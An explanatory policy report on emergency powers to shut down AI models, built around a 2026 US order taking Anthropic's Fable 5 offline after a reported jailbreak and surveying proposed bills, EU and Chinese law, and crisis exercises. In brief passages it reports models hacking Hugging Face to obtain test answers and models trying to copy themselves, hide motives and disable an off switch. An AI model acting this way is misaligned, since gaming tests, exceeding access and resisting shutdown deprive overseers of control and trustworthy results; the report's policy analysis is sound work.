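There is a serious case for what the government did that Friday night. Anthropic itself had said that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, and a credible company had just reported a way around them. Officials could not tell in an evening how far the jailbreak went. If they stopped the model needlessly, they could restore it, but they could not undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. They also could not simply trust Anthropic's reassurances, because the company was losing business every hour the model was off and was preparing to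 sell shares to the public.

The threshold rule from decision theory supports this argument up to a point. If an attack would have done a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown, officials should have acted even if the chance of an attack was only about 1%. But the rule counts only the harm that a shutdown would prevent. If attackers could have done nine-tenths of the damage with another model, the threshold rises to about 9%. If they could have done all of it, shutting down Fable 5 would have prevented no harm. The evidence about other models therefore mattered more than whether the jailbreak worked.

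Critics also point out that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models for this reason would have to withdraw them all. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. A company that finds a flaw in its own model now has a reason to hesitate before reporting it.

The order also fits badly with the powers behind it, which are meant to keep technology from foreign armies and spies. Lutnick reportedly wanted the models offline altogether. Under the letter, an American hacker could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship. Laur wants courts to look for this kind of mismatch when they ask whether officials have used an emergency power for some other purpose.

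A weekend shutdown was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. The shutdown became harder to defend as Anthropic and outside experts produced evidence that weaker models could do the same things, while the government kept its own evidence private.

### How the order does on the five tests

Lutnick signed the order, and a US official said he acted at the president's direction. It is not clear who signed the later pause on cryptography research. Nobody independent had to certify the danger before Lutnick signed, whereas the engineer had to do so before the mayor closed the bridge. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI did such assessments. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not make clear whether it ran them before or after the letter.

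Anthropic had only an afternoon, and perhaps the morning as well, to object, and could do so only by telephone. It says the government gave it only spoken evidence, which made a detailed reply difficult. American users received no notice before they lost access to the models.

The order ended after 18 days because the two sides reached a deal. If it had been set to expire after a week, Lutnick would have had to justify renewing it while the experts' objections were fresh. Duncan (2026) reported that the government had still given no official explanation as of 18 June. A congressional committee eventually questioned Kessler, who would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called. By then the models had been available again for about two weeks, so the committee could no longer influence the decision.

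### Users abroad

The order was aimed at foreigners, who had the least say in it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Foreign users could not vote for the people who made the decision, and the American lawmakers who objected wrote mostly about American companies and competitiveness. Like the ministers in the invented water company case, Lutnick had little incentive to consider the harm to foreign users.

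Politicians in Europe concluded that they should depend less on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Allies would remember the shutdown even though the government could restore the models within days of deciding to.

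The United States could have quickly consulted at least one ally. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so US officials could have called London to get a second technical opinion and learn what British users stood to lose. The 26 June concession covered only a set of American organisations and their staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

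## What emergency powers over AI exist or have been proposed?

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it relied on export rules, because no federal law gave officials a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model. Officials still had no such power in December. Members of Congress have proposed several, the European Commission has had one since August, and China can apply its general emergency laws.

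| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger and standard of proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, with an unpublished framework | None, because companies volunteer for the review | Formally, the company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | The secretary "determines" that a listed incident has occurred | Homeland Security secretary |
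| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate in December | None, because every advanced model needs approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in the House | A dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated privately, then leaked | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A court |
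| California's frontier AI law | In force, with new bills pending | None, because the law contains no shutdown power | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission |
| China's emergency laws | In force | An incident or warning, graded by severity | Officials at the matching level of government |

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

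In Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the June shutdown, President Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before the companies give it to other trusted partners, such as those that run critical infrastructure. Agencies use classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether the order covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define the "covered frontier models" it applies to, and that dangerous models could escape review if their developers declined to take part.

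The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August, but it was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5.

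In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

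### What would the AI Kill Switch Act allow?

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as Semafor reported in *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Having an earlier version to use could matter a great deal to a hospital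 that depends on the model.

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
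- it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence first, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The bill might not have covered either of the summer's best-known cases. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had shown that an incident on this list had occurred. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured when the model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and attacked a real company.

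The trigger is very wide for other cases, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, an AI agent ignoring an instruction while working for a power company might count as a loss of control. The secretary could then act even if nobody had been hurt, but would have to wait for deaths or heavy losses before acting on some kinds of misuse.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives users no such right, so a firm like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would need another legal route.

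The order would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Both gaps would be easy to fix. The missing expiry date matters more, because a company that lost its appeal might never get a second hearing.

The instruments also differ in what happens after the government acts:

| Instrument | Time limit | Review | Penalty for disobeying |
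|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 30 days for the examination | None set out in the order | None, officially |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None on the shutdown order | The secretary, within about a week, and an appeals court | Up to $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act | None fixed | EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's emergency laws | Until officials have the danger under control | Mainly higher officials | Fines, closure or loss of a licence |

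### Three bills for the Commerce Department

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. If such limits worked, officials would have more time to notice a danger and might need emergency orders less often.

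Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their AI safety bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with civil penalties for violations. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this authority would let the government act before anything had gone wrong.

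The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models, but most of the bill, including most of the new system meant to supply evidence for such orders, would take effect only after 18 months. This is better than having no power if a danger appears in the first month, but early orders would probably rest on the same kind of hurried evidence as the June shutdown. Giving those orders a short expiry date would reduce the risk.

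Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get a license from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. Officials who needed another week of tests would not have to declare an emergency, because the model would stay unreleased anyway. But a slow or hostile regulator could hold back a safe model by doing nothing. Licensing also doesn't address a model that turns out to be dangerous after its approval.

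Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July. That version was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones on audits, transparency and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version comes from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Without binding safety standards, officials would have more freedom to decide what counts as dangerous, and companies would find those decisions harder to predict or challenge.

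Senators have negotiated over a bill whose September draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

No proposal is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, but sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

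### Anthropic's bill would put a judge first

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that such a risk existed.

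If the government goes to court first, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. In June a judge could have asked Commerce why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the weaker models that found the same flaws. But a judge might hesitate to call a risk "imminent" when nobody knows whether an attacker has discovered the jailbreak, and waiting for better evidence may delay the order too long.

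In the draft, a slower step comes before the court is involved. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If they noticed the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment, the deadline for reporting it could still be more than a month away. AI companies themselves could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

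Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is probably true if the export rules allow what the government did in June, but many lawyers doubt that they do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making models hard to stop, because two of its own were recently taken offline. The company says the bill contains proposals it has promoted since June.

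### States require reports, not shutdowns

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, but the law does not let the state stop the model.

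An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In November 2026, the state issued nonbinding recommendations on emergency shutdown. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

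A shutdown plan is useful even if no official can order a company to use it. Practising the plan lets a company stop a model in minutes and find out beforehand whether other systems, such as billing, depend on the model. But the company would still decide whether the danger justified losing its customers.

### Can Brussels act within days?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. Unlike the White House's request to OpenAI, this one is authorised by a published law, which sets the fine and lets the company go to court.

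The normal route is slow. The Commission first asks for documents and, if those are not enough, can evaluate the model itself. Independent scientists on an official panel can help the process start sooner by sending a "qualified alert" about a specific risk. The Commission may then hold talks with the provider, which can offer binding commitments instead of withdrawing the model.

The provider also has a right to be heard, usually with at least ten working days to respond. Under the EU product law that the AI Act applies here, the Commission can act before hearing the provider if there is an urgent threat to health, safety or other public interests. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

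On paper, the Commission could therefore demand a withdrawal within days. Making a company comply could take longer, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. A challenge in the EU's General Court would not automatically suspend the request, but the court's president can quickly suspend it while the case continues.

The Commission's power also applies only within the EU. If it took a model off the European market, an attacker in another country could still use the model against European targets. In a cyberattack, quickly calling the government of the country where the developer is based might achieve more than withdrawing the model from the EU.

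### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade many emergencies from ordinary to especially serious, and the grade determines which level of government takes charge. In February 2025, a revised national emergency plan added AI risks to this system, alongside older dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks.

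If an AI agent began to disrupt hospitals in several Chinese provinces, monitoring staff would report the incident upwards, officials would grade its severity, and a higher authority would take over if the local one could not cope. Regulators can already order a company that breaks the rules on generative AI to suspend its service. In a major security emergency, the State Council, China's central government, can approve temporary limits on internet communications in particular regions.

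China's emergency system has an advantage in speed. Local officials know whom to call because they use the same chain of command for floods and chemical leaks, and the law requires them to prepare in advance. But a warning is only useful if somebody has decided what to measure in an AI model and what reading should trigger the next step, and China's rules are much less developed for AI than for floods.

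The Emergency Response Law also requires officials to keep measures proportionate and to stop them once the danger is under control. These limits are hard to enforce because Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party and journalists who question an emergency order take a serious risk. An official who acts too harshly is more likely to be held accountable by a superior than by the people the order harmed.

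### Is a new power safer than an improvised one?

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that governments will invoke emergency powers over AI before any emergency exists. The June order gives his warning some support, because the NSA wanted emergency controls before anyone had reported the jailbreak. The national emergencies that American presidents have renewed for decades also support it. A law that offers a quick answer to AI risks could tempt officials to describe ordinary policy problems as emergencies.

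The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers Frazier's objection by requiring an incident first. The SAFE AI Act allows earlier action but carries more of the risk he describes. Neither approach is clearly right for every danger. Waiting for an incident is reasonable if the first is likely to be small, such as an agent ignoring an instruction, but not if it could be an engineered disease.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government already controls AI releases without any emergency law. He thinks the voluntary review works as licensing because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, although the executive order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Conner worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, an administration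 could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, and the public might never find out.

There is no evidence that this has happened, but Conner's argument doesn't depend on it, because publishing rules lets people check whether officials follow them. Some of the tests have to stay classified, since a list of the hacking tasks a model must fail would be useful to hackers. The definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision and the name of the person who makes it are much less sensitive.

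Supporters of shutdown powers reply that governments will improvise without them. LawAI takes no position on whether the June order was wise, but objects that officials had to scramble to use powers never designed for AI and that the company got no due process. According to Computer Weekly, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its system.

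Conner largely agrees with them. He accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. So the main disagreement is with people like Frazier, who expect the power itself to lead to abuse.

The supporters are right that the government still has powers without a new law, but it could also keep improvising with them after one passes. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the export rules untouched, so a commerce secretary who disliked the act's limits could send another private letter instead. British ministers likewise imposed the lockdown under an older law that the Coronavirus Act's limits did not affect. Conner would apply the same safeguards "regardless of the authority used". Without a clause like that, a carefully limited power may go unused.

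### What does the US Constitution allow?

A president generally needs a law to justify an emergency order, as the Supreme Court's rulings on the steel mills and the tariffs showed. Even a clear law would be subject to several constitutional limits.

Due process normally entitles people to a hearing before the government deprives them of property, but courts allow exceptions for urgent dangers. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy rotten poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, noting that a mining company could ask for temporary relief and get a response within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act also gives the secretary five days to respond, but it counts silence as a response. A court might well accept the immediate shutdown but object to letting the secretary respond with silence.

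Free speech is a harder problem. The US government has to meet a very high standard to stop a publication in advance, and it failed to meet that standard in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, in a case about export controls on encryption software. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a model's answers or weights. An order to stop running a model because it helps people attack power stations would be easier to defend than an order about which opinions it may express. An order meant to punish a company for its own views would be unconstitutional however dangerous its model was.

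The government must also pay for private property it takes for public use. If officials took over a data centre to run their own programs, the owner would have a strong claim to compensation. A company that had to switch off a model for two weeks would have a weaker one, because courts often treat temporary limits on the use of property as regulation rather than a taking.

The Constitution also complicates Conner's suggestion of a congressional override, because under *INS v. Chadha* the president could veto it. Congress could avoid this with a law that ends every shutdown after, say, 14 days unless Congress passes an extension.

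### Why can't an order recall released weights?

All of these powers depend on someone being able to switch the model off. A developer can do that while the model runs only on computers it controls or rents, but not once other people have copies of the weights.

A model's weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. There may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries by the time an official has read the first report of a problem.

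In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people who already had copies kept them.

A government can still make a released model harder to use by ordering websites to stop hosting its files and cloud companies to stop running it. The cloud orders matter for the largest models because few people own enough specialised chips to run them. But smaller versions run on ordinary computers, and foreign companies may ignore the orders. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a company that only publishes weights, since it applies to companies that offer their technology through a hosted service or something similar.

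The same difficulty could arise without a deliberate release, if thieves stole the weights or a model copied them to other computers. A developer could then obey a shutdown order within minutes while a copy kept running elsewhere. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the useful power is to delay publication, as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would do. The EU can also ask a provider to restrict a model before it reaches the market.

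## How can a government prepare to decide about AI in days and still answer for it?

In June 2026 American officials found a legal power they could use against Anthropic's models within a day, but they had no published test for when to use it. Before an emergency, a government can agree on such a test, train people to check warnings, prepare milder measures and decide when an order will end. Much of this takes months or years, so it has to start before anyone knows what the emergency will be.

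### Build capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that democratic governments should regulate AI lightly for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it later. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but doubt anyone can predict which rules AI will need. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure because the stakes are so high.

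Most of their proposals give officials information or staff. Companies would report regularly on their most advanced models. A rule that the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. A "reserve corps" of industry experts could advise the government in an emergency.

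Winter and Bullock also want agencies, not statutes, to define which models the rules cover, because agencies can update a definition faster. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning model, not counting the cost of earlier experiments. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new law to lower the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar fixed threshold.

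A government that builds up its power to regulate may be too eager to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and better testing don't let anyone stop a model, and that elected bodies can oversee the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because they think the US government has already abused existing ones to punish Anthropic. Their reply is a good answer for the measures they propose, but the government also needs a narrow legal power to act on what its experts find, or it may improvise again as it did in June.

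### What should set off an emergency order?

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An incident counts as urgent, even if nobody has been hurt yet, when a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model itself. For other incidents, officials consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether several small incidents share a cause.

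The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Because the researchers chose the incidents themselves and tested only ten, the test can't show how often the criteria would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

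Its most useful finding is that existing laws usually apply only after harm occurs. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn of that harm. By contrast, countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues propose acting before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

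A trigger only starts the process, so officials also need a standard of evidence for issuing an order. Suppose an agency receives 100 serious warnings a year, of which ten are true. It can consult two independent laboratories that are each right 80% of the time.

| Standard of evidence | Orders a year | Needless orders | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory raises the alarm | 42 | 32 | Fewer than one |
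| Both laboratories raise the alarm | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The right standard depends on the measure. A legislature could require one alarm before blocking a few kinds of request and two before taking a whole model offline.

Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, would also require that, before restricting an American model that runs on its developer's computers, the government show that open-weight or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. This would have made officials address the central dispute over Fable 5. Taken literally, though, the requirement would stop officials from restricting the model that is easiest to misuse just because a determined expert could get the same capability from another one. They could instead apply the threshold rule, which counts only the harm a restriction would prevent.

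Good evidence about that harm is scarce. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that most work on AI and cyberattacks has tested what models can do before release, and that governments know much less about what attackers achieve with them.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments often rank dangers by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments start with what they would need to be able to do in many different crises.

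They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they varied three features of each kind. For a cyberattack, the features were whether anyone intended it, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. For each scenario, raters then judged whether each government capability, such as cutting off a model's computing power, would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether there was any substitute. They also scored how much the capability would help and the harm it might do to others.

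In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities and judged that all but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response.

Getting government bodies to work together ranked near the top under most strategies, but it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. A government that only improved its coordination might therefore still be unable to contain such a model.

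The team acknowledges that its ratings are informed guesses, because no government has handled most of these crises, and it treats its rankings as tentative. The method also doesn't specify when to act, so it can't replace triggers. Its easiest advice to follow is still sound, which is to choose a lead body for each kind of crisis now and check that the body's contacts in companies and allied governments would respond. Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach days sooner if someone had done this.

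### Experts who already know the models

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent American agency built around the testing body CAISI. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and would have 72 hours to check any later report of an acute danger.

Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against test results it already had. That is plausible for a jailbreak in a model the agency knows well, but less so if the developer has changed the model since the review or the warning concerns something nobody thought to test.

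Such an agency would also need far more staff. Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while the Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that European governments pay AI experts nearly as much as industry does, because all its other proposals depend on having these experts.

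People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have often worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, make them wait before joining the industry, use several competing evaluators, and fund the agency with public money instead of company fees. He adds that the June process was already open to capture, since a chief executive's private report to a cabinet secretary helped start it.

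Winter and Bullock's reserve corps is more exposed to this problem, because its members would come from the private sector. The government could publish members' financial interests and exclude anyone with a stake in the company concerned or its rivals. In a small field, that might exclude nearly everyone, so an agreement to borrow testers from an allied country would help. A published vote with reasons, like the one the FDA's advisers took on the first Covid-19 vaccine, would let outsiders see whether the experts disagreed.

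### Steps short of a shutdown

Rasser would match the response to what the testers found.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Fix it and monitor the model |
| Moderate help with misuse | Set conditions, narrow access and keep more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Restrict the model temporarily and require a fix |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and hold a classified review |

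The government would have to prove its case. An emergency order would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision within 30 days, and companies could challenge it in court. Maldonado also wants written notice, time to respond and a right of appeal. She models this on how security researchers handle software flaws. They tell the company privately, give it a deadline, and take further action only if it fails to fix the problem.

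A company could use the notice period to stall while attackers exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the government can issue a mild, temporary restriction with the notice and hear the company while the restriction is in force. The government should also be able to skip the milder steps if the evidence is strong enough.

Officials may, by contrast, use mild measures too often. The gentlest step, a private request like the one about GPT-5.6, is also the hardest to challenge. Every restriction, however small, should therefore have a written reason, a named decision-maker and an end date.

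### Agreements ready in a drawer

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Chatham House, urges governments to draft international agreements before an AI crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft had existed for years, so countries could agree more quickly once they had the political will.

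They think countries must already agree on a draft's scope and main duties, governments must be able to choose the parts that fit the crisis, and existing institutions must be ready to enforce it. Crossing an agreed "red line" could then activate a particular part, such as a duty to report attempts to design biological weapons with AI.

An unsigned draft is not binding, and the report itself says that the United States and China have little interest in enforceable limits. Kigali shows that a draft can speed up a deal governments already want, but it doesn't show that a draft would persuade rivals to make a deal over a weekend. Smaller agreements are more promising. For example, two countries' AI safety institutes could promise to share test results within 12 hours without having to settle any larger dispute.

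The response to the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, gives some support to the smaller approach. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated it, partly through informal contacts between experts. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend private diplomatic channels like the nuclear hotline. A message may reveal what a government doesn't know, or reach the state that launched the attack. Agreeing on the wording in advance would reduce that risk. For example, a government could ask whether the other side had seen the same attack without explaining how its own analysts had detected it.

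*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. Much of this work is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises do not treat such events as inevitable. If the companies have the only finished draft laws when a crisis comes, legislators with a week to act may well use them.

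### What happened when officials rehearsed?

In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times, with 50 players in all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven were current or former top officials, ten were government staff, and the rest were analysts. The players acted as the president's national security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

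The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to contain it. The government could hardly do both, but the players agreed more readily on steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

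They also found that the government had no detailed plan and little ability to shut down only the affected systems. It would depend on AI companies for expertise and on network owners for information.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports similar trouble among European officials. In sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake.

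The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold for one. They had to rely on FlowGPT's developer for an account of the risk, and international negotiations moved too slowly. Then an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the officials lost most of the influence they had gained by dealing with the developer.

Other responses may be more useful than restricting AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 people dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them, but their top priority was better monitoring for new diseases.

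These exercises are good at exposing missing plans, but they are weak evidence about which decisions would work, because the organisers wrote the consequences. Players in the RAND and European exercises took the roles of ministers or presidential advisers, so they practised making an emergency decision but not defending it to a hostile committee or a judge. A better rehearsal would include an opposition leader, a lawyer for the company and a judge who could rule against the government.

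American agencies have also rehearsed with industry. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that the cyber defence agency ran to help write a guide to handling AI security incidents. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) covers a half-day event in April with 14 executives, aimed at speeding up the army's use of AI agents for cyber defence.

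### Can AI help officials decide?

Officials could save a lot of time by using AI models to read hundreds of pages overnight, list possible responses and check whether three alarming reports all relied on the same test. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models to rate government capabilities because a full assessment would need thousands of judgements, but they say experts must first check the models' ratings.

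AI can also play an opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes an exercise in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI that imitated Russian behaviour in the Arctic. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged how plausible its behaviour was. Plausible behaviour can still be inaccurate, so officials who practise against the AI may learn to expect moves that Russia would never make.

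The more serious objection is that officials may hand the decision to an AI without noticing. If a minister has 20 minutes to choose among three options that an AI has drafted, a system nobody elected has decided which options to leave out. The company that built it may also have an interest in the result. And if the government restricts a model its own staff rely on, the staff may lose access to it in the middle of the crisis, as the NSA's red teams did in June.

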